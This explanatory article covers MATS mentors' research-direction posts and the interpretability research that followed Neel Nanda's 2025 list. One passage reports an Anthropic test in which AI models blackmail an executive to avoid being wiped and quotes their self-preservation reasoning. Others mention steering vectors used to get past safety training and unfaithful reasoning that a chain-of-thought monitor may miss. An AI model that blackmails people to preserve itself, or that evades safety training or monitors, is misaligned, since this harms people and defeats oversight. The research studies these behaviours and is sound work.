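# MATS mentors' research-direction posts for applicants

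## What the posts are and how applicants meet them

MATS is a research fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance. Each fellow spends about three months on a project under a mentor, typically a researcher at an AI company or a nonprofit. Some mentors publish the problems they would like fellows to work on. These research-direction posts range from dozens of open questions on a forum to a single paragraph on the fellowship's website. Applicants read them to decide whom to apply to and, in some cases, what to propose.

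The programme grew out of a small trial in 2021, called ML Alignment Theory Scholars, with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. For the last exercise, Hubinger picked a set of existing research posts and each participant signed up to explain and extend one, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives that cohort's size as 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest up to then, and in 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. Even so, it selects only about 4–7% of applicants.

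The winter 2027 cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. It also funds up to $16,000 a month of computing in technical streams and up to $8,000 in the others. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed.

MATS sorts its research into seven tracks: empirical, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Each track contains streams. A stream is one mentor, or a group of mentors, with a research focus and a say in which fellows to take. Applicants who progress in a track may apply to as many of its streams as they like. On its *Winter 2026* page, MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors.

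Applications for winter 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, and MATS handled them in three stages. Applicants first submitted their background, some short answers and the names of two referees, and took a 20-minute reasoning test. In September, MATS centrally evaluated applicants on the empirical track with one or two standardised assessments of coding and of research taste, meaning judgment about which problems and experiments are worth doing. Those who did well enough then chose and ranked streams, as did applicants on the other tracks, who skipped these assessments. In October and early November, mentors read the applications to their streams, often set interviews or work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS then matched the applicants' rankings with the mentors'. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026.

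In 2025, candidates filled in a general form and then applied to a particular mentor, who judged them mainly on their answers to that mentor's questions and on prior research. MATS advised them that one strong application could be worth more than several moderate ones. Under that system, a mentor's post mattered early in the process. Now an applicant on the empirical track can fail a coding test before any mentor's priorities are considered.

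Neel Nanda's stream still has its own application process. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks to explain their behaviour. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) set his stream's deadline at 23 December, earlier than the other streams' deadlines. About 32 people entered a five-week online trial, the exploration phase, and about 8 of them could continue to the 12-week in-person research phase. Nanda's posts probably matter more to his applicants than most mentors' posts do to theirs, because his applicants apply to his stream from the start.

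### The forms the posts take

A long list of open questions gives applicants the most to work with. Nanda's *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* (2025) is the main example. He wrote it for his February 2025 application round and copied it to a public forum because he thought it might interest other people. It covers six areas, and its questions vary widely in size. One is whether a model reaches the same output if a researcher keeps the first few lines of its reasoning and has it regenerate the rest. A reader commented that almost anyone could get started on that. Nanda admits he has no idea how to research others, such as whether models really think in concepts.

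Most streams offer much less text. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, from 2026, has one paragraph on method, which is to work out what stands between the present and where researchers want the field to be when AI reaches human level, then choose problems that can be studied with today's models. It gives three examples, including detecting deception. An applicant can learn Nanda's outlook from the page but won't find a ready-made project there. Its brevity doesn't show that he had given up on lists, since a stream page is a different venue from a forum post. Arthur Conmy's entry in the empirical track, as MATS published it in May 2026, is shorter still. His stream evaluates interpretability techniques on safety problems, which can mean building new techniques or benchmarks for existing ones.

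Some mentors describe their research direction mainly elsewhere and link to it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, invites people to apply if they would be excited by the direction in a particular blog post. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page adds a few sample tasks, such as finding counterexamples to proposed algorithms. In an earlier round, the research organisation Forethought ran a stream on AI macrostrategy, which asks how the transition to advanced AI will go and how to prepare for it. MATS's *Forethought* page lists topics from space governance to paying misaligned AIs for their help, and links to project ideas under "project selection". Applicants have to read more when they follow these links, but they get a better picture of how the mentors argue than a paragraph could give. The AI Futures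 Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, puts a numbered list of potential projects on its own MATS page, so its applicants don't need to follow a link to find them.

Team Shard, the stream run by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, recruits differently. In their post for summer 2026, Turner and Cloud cite past results and the jobs their former fellows now hold, and they quote fellows on what the stream did for them. They set no problems. Each mentor meets every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, and the whole team has a weekly lunch in person. The summer 2025 cohort also lifted weights together twice a week. The mentors chose the testimonials, so these are weak evidence of what a typical fellow gets. The meeting times are more useful, and posts that list open questions usually omit them.

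Applicants have to turn to MATS's *Team Shard* page to learn about the research itself, which it describes under three broad headings. One is discovering new techniques, and another is formalising shard theory, an account of how values form that Turner helped to develop. Under the last, "Something else", the mentors welcome any conceptually motivated experimental work that makes advanced AI safer. Advertising the mentors rather than specific problems makes some sense when the remit is so wide.

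### How much the fellow gets to choose

Most stream pages have a separate statement on project selection, and these statements vary more than the posts do. A post's level of detail doesn't necessarily indicate how much choice applicants have over their project.

One of the more restrictive streams, in MATS's May 2026 empirical track, builds cybersecurity benchmarks from real incidents. Its mentors assign the direction but leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". In another, from the November 2026 empirical track, all fellows work on a single project about monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users. The mentor recommends against side work, but he hopes that after a few weeks a fellow will understand the project better than he does and have a view on where it should go.

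Mentors in the middle offer options. The mentor of a stream on AI control (methods for keeping an AI system safe to use even if it tries to subvert them) proposes several projects by default but also lets fellows pitch their own. In a stream on AI and biological risk, from MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* page, the mentor pitches a few broad areas, then mentor and fellow choose one together and narrow it down. ARC's mentors also choose the project with the fellow, but within ARC's research goals.

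Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who work on how AI could leave people without economic power, ask applicants to choose a project at the application stage. According to MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine* page, applicants will have to sharpen one of three listed projects into a more specific question or propose their own. The mentors keep a veto. How applicants respond to the list is effectively part of the assessment for this stream, so those who only skim it are at a disadvantage.

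Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, gives fellows the most freedom in principle. He explains in MATS's May 2026 theory track that he will not tell them to work on a particular direction, because in his experience good research depends on a person's own motivation. He does want projects to build on his group's method, or at least to be informed by it. Applicants also have to do some of the work of choosing a direction, since the criteria on MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page include whether the directions a candidate has settled on fit a well-developed account of how the work would help.

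Applicants to the Anthropic stream can't know which project they will work on or which of its eleven mentors they will get, because both are decided after admission. The mentors share one application. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, the programme opens with a "Project Pitch Session" in which researchers present projects they would like to see done, and fellows may pitch as well. Fellows then have about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences. From the second week they have an assigned project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor. The areas on the page are useful for judging whether the general kind of work appeals, but there would be little point in building an application around one of them.

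Many streams, including Team Shard's and Conmy's, have only a stock sentence saying that mentors will talk through project ideas with the fellow, which could describe almost any of the arrangements above. MATS (2026) says that mentors vary in how directive they are, and that most fellows scope their project with their mentor in the early weeks, often rethinking an initial idea. Applicants who care about this would do well to ask at interview.

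### Older lists of open problems

The closest precedent for the mentors' lists of open questions is Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022–2023), a series of posts for people new to the field who wanted to know where to start. Nanda sorted the problems into nine categories, explained why each mattered, and graded the difficulty from A to D. An A problem might take a beginner a few days to two weeks, while a C problem could fill a two- or three-month internship, which is about the length of a MATS research phase. The series did not come with supervision. Nanda apologised that he had little capacity to mentor people himself, said that finding a mentor was hard in general, and suggested writing to junior researchers. Another researcher made a spreadsheet where people could put their names next to problems and look for collaborators.

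The series seems to have had some influence. The forum post *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* attributes much of the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the supply of concrete project ideas and introductory material from Nanda and others, and criticizes the lack of an equivalent for research on deceptive AI. This is one insider's impression, and the effect of the problem lists is hard to separate from that of the tutorials and software that came with them.

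Lists of this kind go out of date quickly. By July 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, a safety organisation where Sharkey then worked, had more ideas than it could pursue, and published them as *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (Sharkey, 2024). One reason the team gave was that Nanda's list was over a year and a half old and many of its ideas no longer reflected the frontier, and Nanda agreed. The team put a name beside each idea, warned that not every member rated every project highly, and invited interested readers to get in touch. In January 2025 Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 co-authors, including Nanda, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a full review of the field's unsolved problems.

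Anyone could pick up a problem from these lists at any time, and nobody was obliged to look at the result. A MATS post has a deadline, which was February 28 for Nanda's February 2025 list, and a mentor will choose some of the applicants and supervise them. So applicants have to think about what the mentor wants to see as well as whether a problem is interesting. For the majority who don't get in, and for readers who never apply, a post like Nanda's ends up as an open-problem list of the older sort.

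### Some interpretability terms

Nanda's posts assume readers know some technical terms. A language model is a network of many layers, and as it processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called "activations". Researchers can record all of these numbers, but Nanda said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that they know exactly what is happening mathematically and don't know what it means.

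A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is one attempt to find out. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a list of activations using a few active units, called **latents**, out of a very large number, and then to rebuild the original list from them. In a common version, if x is the list of activations, the latents are f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the reconstruction is x̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to keep down both the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², and a penalty that grows as more latents become active. In a comment on Apollo Research's list, one reader described an SAE trained on GPT-4 with 256,000 latents and a limit of 256 active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept, so that a person can name it by looking at the texts that activate it, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

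A **probe** is much simpler. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fits a basic classifier to tell them apart. The researcher has to decide in advance what to look for, whereas an SAE may find concepts nobody thought to look for. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

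A **steering vector** is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. One way to get one is to subtract the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. Turner's stream helped establish the technique with work on GPT-2-XL. It appeals to researchers largely because it takes little compute, since the model needs no retraining.

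The **chain of thought** is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers can read it without special tools, and they can edit it or cut it short to see what the model does next. They disagree about whether it faithfully reflects the computation that produces the answer.

A **baseline** is the simpler method that a new method must beat to show that it is useful. In his February 2025 post, Nanda asks for projects on tasks that a person could define without mentioning interpretability, with a reasonably fair comparison with methods that don't look inside the model. If a probe catches 90% of a model's lies, but asking the model a follow-up question also catches 90%, there is little reason to build the probe.

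## Neel Nanda's February 2025 list and what research found

Nanda posted *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* on 6 February 2025. Its six areas are, in order, reasoning models, sparse autoencoders, model diffing, safety-relevant behaviour, beating baselines on real tasks, and testing the field's assumptions. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, were so new then that Nanda would have welcomed careful experiments that did not involve studying their internals. He was already less keen on sparse autoencoders than in earlier rounds.

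The reasoning models Nanda had in mind, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1, have since been superseded. Later work on his questions mostly used open models small enough for a fellow to run, including Google's Gemma 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate r1.

### How an entry is built

In one of his fullest entries, on model diffing, Nanda asks what happens to a model during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and whether researchers can interpret only the difference between the two versions. He is interested because worrying properties such as goal seeking may arise at this stage. Having the original model for comparison should help, but he had seen little work showing that it does. He advises starting with one capability, such as refusing requests, and suggests an easy first experiment in which researchers run both versions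 on the same text and measure where their predictions differ, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). He cites earlier work, including a finding that training a model not to be toxic disconnects the relevant neurons without deleting them, and links to code that his fellows had released.

Other entries supply other parts. For reasoning models he names a version of Qwen with only 1.5 billion parameters, and two datasets, GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), adding that both may be too easy. Under safety-relevant behaviour he warns that the most interesting behaviour tends to appear in the largest models, which he doesn't recommend to anyone without experience of running them. Few entries have all of these parts. "Is superposition real?" stands alone in the last area, with no experiment attached. (Superposition is the idea that a model packs more concepts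 into its activations than the activations have dimensions.)

Nanda had already answered some of the questions he listed. He writes "Not really" after asking whether SAEs can serve as good probes, and again after asking whether they can help a model unlearn a concept. He is more positive about using them to steer a model. He also lists successes, such as a former fellow's use of steering vectors to get past models' safety training cheaply. An applicant who proposed testing whether SAEs make good probes would have been late, since Nanda already had an answer and the main paper on the question came out later that month. Two fellows had also already trained the tools for one of the model-diffing papers described below. The papers on reasoning models came later in 2025.

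### Does the answer survive if the reasoning is regenerated?

Answering Nanda's question about regenerating a chain of thought after its first K lines requires many runs for each value of K, because the model picks each token partly at random. This repetition is called resampling.

In an invented example, a model has to work out how many boxes of 12 pens a school must buy to get 100 pens. It writes, "100 divided by 12 is a little over 8. But 8 boxes hold only 96 pens," and then reaches the right answer, 9. The researcher deletes everything after the first sentence and has the model finish 100 times. The model answers 9 in 60 runs and 8 in the other 40. When the researcher keeps both sentences and again runs the model 100 times, it answers 9 in 97 runs. The second sentence seems to raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 97%.

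This understates its effect, because in some of the first 100 runs the model will have written much the same second sentence again. Suppose it did so in 50 runs, and 49 of those reached 9. Only 11 of the other 50 did, so the fair comparison is 22% against 97%.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned this into a measure of how much each sentence matters:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

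A is the final answer when the researcher keeps sentence Sᵢ, and A′ is the final answer when the model writes a replacement, Tᵢ. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that only replacements with a different meaning count. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. In the pens example, it is about 2.2 (using natural logarithms), but it would be 0.75 if the researcher included replacements with the same meaning as Sᵢ.

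Bogdan and Macar, both MATS fellows, applied the measure with their colleagues to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They picked 10 competition maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and the team generated 100 continuations at every sentence until more than 98% of them agreed on an answer. So the answer to Nanda's question depends on where the chain is cut, because the outcome is open early on and nearly fixed by the end. A few sentences in between change the odds sharply, and they tend to be ones that set a plan or express doubt about earlier steps. Sentences that recall facts or do arithmetic matter less.

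One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reach the right answer, 19, steadily falls. In sentence 13 the model plans to convert the number to decimal first, and the share jumps. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, does not detect this jump because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

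These results fit Nanda's guess that a reasoning model explores a tree of possible steps and has reflexes for backing out of bad branches. They don't show how typical such turning points are, because the team chose problems on which the outcome was uncertain. On a problem that a model always gets right, regenerating the rest of the chain would change almost nothing. The team also blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results of the two methods were positively correlated on 19 of 20 chains, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20.

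The measure can also hide the effect of removing a sentence, because the model may make the same point a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by resampling again whenever the content came back. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience, and they measure its importance only in runs where the content never returns. MATS lists Macar as the fellow on this paper, which the team presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

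Macar and colleagues tried it on a scenario designed by researchers at Anthropic, in which an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the assistant at 5 pm. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning may include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The test used 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. It took only about one to four attempts to remove such statements for good, and removing them barely changed what the model did (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that formed the plan to use the affair had more effect. Macar and colleagues treat these results as only suggestive evidence that self-preservation was not the motive, because a drive for self-preservation could operate inside a model without depending on those statements.

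Nanda had also asked what happens if someone edits key steps in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences, such as ones expressing doubt or ethical concern, into the blackmail chains and similar chains about whistleblowing. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains had close to zero effect on average. Blackmail fell much more, in some cases to zero, when the team sampled sentences from the model at that point in the chain and kept ones with the intended meaning. Earlier experiments with handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much the text of a chain of thought matters.

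The experiment closest to Nanda's "first K lines" concerns whether the reasoning is faithful. The team gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model MMLU questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a chain of thought in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the chain, and the rise was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often signals a change of course, was 30% less common in hinted chains.

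This matters for the safety strategy Nanda wanted people to test, which is simply to read the chain of thought and look for anything suspicious. The text does carry the hint's influence, since it shifts the answer even after the hint is removed. But the bias is spread over many small choices, so a monitor looking for one false sentence may find nothing to flag. Macar and colleagues' method also takes a lot of compute, with up to 14,400 continuations for a chain of 144 sentences, so they see it more as a tool for studying a model after the fact than for monitoring it live.

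### What does further training change?

A **crosscoder** is a sparse autoencoder that works on two models at once. It reads the activations of an original (base) model and a fine-tuned (chat) model on the same text, and describes both with a single set of latents. Each latent j has one strength, fⱼ, but two directions, one for each model:

- base reconstruction = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)
- chat reconstruction = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

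If a latent's base direction has shrunk to zero length, the latent does not help describe the base model. Researchers at Anthropic, who introduced the method, suggested that such "chat-only" latents were concepts the model learned in fine-tuning. That would answer much of Nanda's question.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these latents were artefacts of the training. To keep the number of active latents down, the original crosscoder's training loss includes a penalty of fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖) for each latent. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, this penalty can push its base direction to zero, because representing it would add more to the penalty than it would take off the reconstruction error. The penalty is also the same for one latent shared by both models as for two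 separate latents, one for each model (2f in either case, if the directions have length 1). So the crosscoder can split a shared concept in two, and the chat model's latent then looks new.

They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them also helped describe the base model. A crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, did much better. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of text and has no penalty on length, so splitting a concept takes two places instead of one. Most of its chat-only latents were specific to the chat model. They included latents for questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user, and several different grounds for refusing a request.

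The team then checked whether these latents affect behaviour. They added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. Over whole replies, even the full set of latents closed only 59% of the gap, and the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as its latents did.

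Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to activate in different places. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what fine-tuning added. MATS lists every author except Nanda as a fellow.

Some of the same people later used a much simpler tool. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens and averaged the result. They could translate this average difference into words or use it as a steering vector. With a model they had trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista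 and a physicist.

To test how informative this was, they gave the results to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and had it guess what each model had been trained for. The 33 fine-tuned models were built on seven originals of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, and others gave bad advice or hid a secret word. With the activation differences and five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Nanda had asked for this kind of fair comparison with a baseline, and the result is evidence that access to the original model can be a big advantage.

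But the result reflects the test models as much as the tool. The texts used to train each model all share a theme, and the model seems to learn to apply that theme everywhere. When the team mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training texts, the traces became much fainter. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer do the task, though some of the models trained on mixed texts also learned their false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Nanda had suggested that a model fine-tuned for one specific task might be easier to analyse. It is, but it may be so easy that success there is little evidence about the models people actually use. Three of the paper's authors, Dumas, Minder and Helena Casademunt, were MATS fellows.

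It also remains unclear how often diffing requires looking inside a model, since a language model can compare the outputs of two versions and describe what has changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically compared this approach with SAE-based diffing, and they proposed measures for the comparison. Two of the researchers were MATS fellows.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler probes?

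An ordinary probe uses thousands of numbers, so it can fit noise when examples are few or badly labelled. If SAE latents stand for real concepts, a probe that uses only a handful of them should be less likely to do this.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs that Google had already trained on it. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a simple classifier to those latents. They compared this with five standard methods that used the raw activations, the simplest being logistic regression. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect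 probe scores 1.

When enough methods are compared, one will win on any given test by luck. So the team imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and only then sees the test score. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improves that score. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and scored slightly worse on average than without SAE probes.

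The team expected that, and went on to test harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class rare, and SAE probes still brought no meaningful improvement. Validation scores would mislead when labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, so for those cases they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent responded to the English words more than to the idea.

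Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why. When both kinds of probe read only the last token of a text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could read every token, as Anthropic's had, they won on 19.6%. That figure dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way of reading every token, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with weaker ordinary probes.

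The same thing happened with interpretability, where SAEs should have their clearest advantage. One latent led the team to discover that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing more often ended in a full stop, which helped identify them. Another led them to wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Logistic regression also revealed both problems. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single grammar latent was right considerably more often than logistic regression.

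The paper thus quantifies the "not really" in Nanda's list. Probing is only one task, and one in which the researcher knows in advance what to look for, so the paper doesn't show that SAEs are useless. Newer types of SAE did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was within the noise. Engels was the MATS fellow on the project.

### The other three areas

Nanda's questions about safety-relevant behaviour include whether a language model can play a social deception game such as Werewolf competently and, if so, whether researchers can find signs that it is modelling the other players. The area on real tasks includes what he calls debugging, which means asking why a model does some particular odd thing and whether probes or SAEs can help to explain and fix it. He also questions the field's assumptions, including whether real models have concepts that they don't represent as directions.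 Probes, steering vectors and SAEs in their usual forms all rely on directions, so they could miss or distort such concepts. He suggests starting with the part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. The crosscoder results make that seem a sensible place to start, because much of the chat model's behaviour was in the part the crosscoder failed to capture.

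## How the posts shape the problems applicants choose

Applicants to Nanda's stream choose a problem and start work on it before he admits anyone, so his suggestions can affect the work of people who never become fellows. In his August 2025 call, for a research phase starting in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. They sent him a write-up and an executive summary, and could spend up to two extra hours on the summary. General learning beforehand didn't count towards the limit. Applicants could submit existing interpretability work instead, but he held it to a higher standard.

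### From application to paper

Nanda planned to take about 32 people into the paid, online exploration phase. They would prepare part-time for three weeks by reading, going to talks and trying projects of a few days with each other, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. The eight or so people with the best sprint projects would go on to the research phase, where each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

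A fellow in Nanda's stream can choose a problem three times: for the application, the sprint and the paper. The August call linked to a long list of suggested problems. Applicants have only that list and Nanda's written advice to guide them, while fellows writing a paper can ask him every week. The list therefore probably influences applications most and papers least. Because most applications are private, outsiders mainly have the papers to check.

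Applicants can also continue working on a problem after they leave the stream. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people who got no further than the exploration phase found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. According to MATS, Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works for him, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take on.

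### What Nanda rewards

Nanda is open to any application that shows strong research skill, but work that matches his interests excites him more. He learns something new from his ideal application, in which the applicant states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up the result clearly. Nanda also values scepticism and good taste in choosing problems.

These criteria can conflict. An applicant who repeated Bogdan and colleagues' resampling experiment on another model would be well within Nanda's interests but would probably teach him little. A surprising result on a question he had never considered might do better, but trying for one is riskier because 12 hours may not be enough to find it. The sensible compromise is probably to choose an area from his list and ask an original question within it. Nanda advises applicants to start with the obvious method and to use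 sparse autoencoders only where something simpler won't work.

Nanda strongly recommended using language models for both writing and coding, because he wanted to see how well people would do research with the tools they would actually have. He supplied a file of papers, tutorials and code, about 600,000 tokens long, to paste into Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He would still reject write-ups that read like careless AI output. In its general rules for summer 2026, by contrast, MATS barred applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a form or work test explicitly allowed it, and warned that it might disqualify people who broke this rule. People applying both to Nanda and to other streams therefore had to follow one rule for his application and another for the rest.

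The December 2025 round had the same outline. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists an exploration phase from 2 February to 6 March 2026 and a research phase from 1 June to 21 August. It doesn't cover the task, the suggested problems or the use of AI, so it isn't clear whether Nanda changed any of them. On 1 December, three weeks before the deadline, Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which explains how the team now chooses problems. Nanda's 2026 stream page lists some problems, including how to explain a model's seemingly concerning action and how to stop models realising they are being tested. It is also unclear whether he has set the same task for any cohort since then.

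### Streams that ask for a proposal

Other streams ask for a plan more often than for a result. For winter 2027, MATS told applicants to expect mostly short questions from streams, though some might ask for a longer research proposal. One person who applied for autumn 2026 answered 14 questions for nine streams, writing about 4,500 words in 20 to 25 hours. The most common kind of question was about a research direction that interested the applicant. Eight streams rejected this applicant, and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer.

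That applicant advises against popular topics and regrets writing to Anthropic about natural language autoencoders when many people were discussing them. They also advise against proposing a follow-up that a paper already suggests, because doing so shows no original thought. In the successful application, they specified which models they would use, how they would evaluate them and what they would conclude from various intermediate results. The applicant calls these tips speculative. They are based on one success and eight rejections, which could have had many causes.

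They make sense, however, because a proposal has no results, so a mentor has to judge the idea itself. An applicant who copies a question from the mentor's own list gives little evidence of taste, since the mentor has already thought of it. In Nanda's task, by contrast, an applicant can take a question from the list and still surprise him with the answer.

An applicant for the summer 2024 cohort, MATS 6.0, concluded that written answers mattered less than research experience close to a mentor's interests. They received twelve interview invitations and five offers in all. Only three of the 13 mentors whose questions they answered offered interviews, and one offer came from a mentor whose questions they hadn't had time to answer. The autumn 2026 applicant, who had no background in AI safety research, thought an essay was the main reason for the OpenAI interview. Both may be right if mentors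 rely more on essays when an applicant has no relevant record.

Both applicants think they spent too long on mentors' past papers. The autumn 2026 applicant read the interviewer's papers closely but never got to discuss them. The 2024 applicant prepared as if for a quiz, then found that some mentors' current interests had nothing to do with their earlier work, though some background reading did help. A recent research-direction post, even one paragraph long, may therefore be a better guide to what a mentor wants to supervise than all their published work.

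Some mentors approach applicants who haven't applied to them. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 13 hours on applications to particular streams. A mentor yeedrag hadn't applied to then asked for a research proposal as a three-hour test, but this didn't lead to an offer.

### What applicants gain

The posts most obviously help newcomers get started. Without them, someone with 12 hours and no experience could easily spend half that time on a question that turns out to be impossible or already solved. Of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025, five had done very little interpretability before. That is encouraging, but it isn't clear how much the list helped, because he also offers tutorials and deliberately selects for promise over credentials.

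Applicants who choose a problem from a post also draw on the mentor's research taste. Nanda argues that taste takes very little time to use but a long time to acquire, because researchers get slow and unreliable feedback on their choice of problems. He sees his main role as a supervisor as lending fellows his taste and helping them develop their own. He can meet only a few pairs each week, while any number of people can read a list of problems. A list can't fully replace a supervisor, though, since supervisors use much of their taste to notice flawed experiments and dead ends once work is under way.

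Finally, a post makes the fellow and mentor more likely to want the same project. A mentor who suggested a problem usually knows the literature and has a reason to care about the answer. This match can fail when a programme reveals its projects late. yeedrag objects to a London programme that admits people before pairing them with a project, because someone with a clear agenda may find that nothing on offer fits it. In another programme, yeedrag passed the first round and then found none of the projects interesting.

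### What it costs them

If everyone reads the same list, many will pick the same few problems, probably the easy ones with a dataset attached. This is worse for applicants than for the field, because five independent attempts at one experiment are a useful check on the result, but the fifth is unlikely to teach Nanda anything new. A long list spreads applicants out, and Nanda can tell them which questions he has seen too often. A one-paragraph stream page avoids the crowding by naming hardly any problems, but it gives newcomers less help.

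Questions also go out of date. The February 2025 list included some that Nanda had already answered. Posts for applicants are more likely to stay current than general lists, because mentors have a reason to revise them for each round. In August, six months later, Nanda linked to a list of his current interests. People who find an old post through a search and don't check what has happened since are more likely to choose an outdated question.

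Deference is a harder problem. Applicants who want a place have a reason to work on what the mentor finds exciting, whether or not it seems important to them. If the mentor is wrong, a whole cohort may make the same mistake. Nanda rewards surprises and invites evidence against the field's assumptions, presumably including some of his own, but he also decides which surprises are interesting. The stronger defence is that beginners would often choose worse problems on their own, and that fellows can disagree more usefully once they know the subject. This seems right for a first 12-hour project, but it is less convincing for someone who arrives with a considered agenda.

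Some people find that no mentor lists anything like their interests. In an online discussion of MATS, one would-be applicant with no technical background wanted a mentor who would let them think and write about intelligence until they had a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want to test specific hypotheses, and the person was unsure whether to apply. A mentor in the discussion said he had chosen his latest fellows partly because they seemed happy to sit and think for the whole programme. But he added that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that other people can readily assess, even when their mentors would prefer careful thought. So making the posts vaguer wouldn't, on its own, do much to encourage this kind of work.

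### Do the posts cause the choices?

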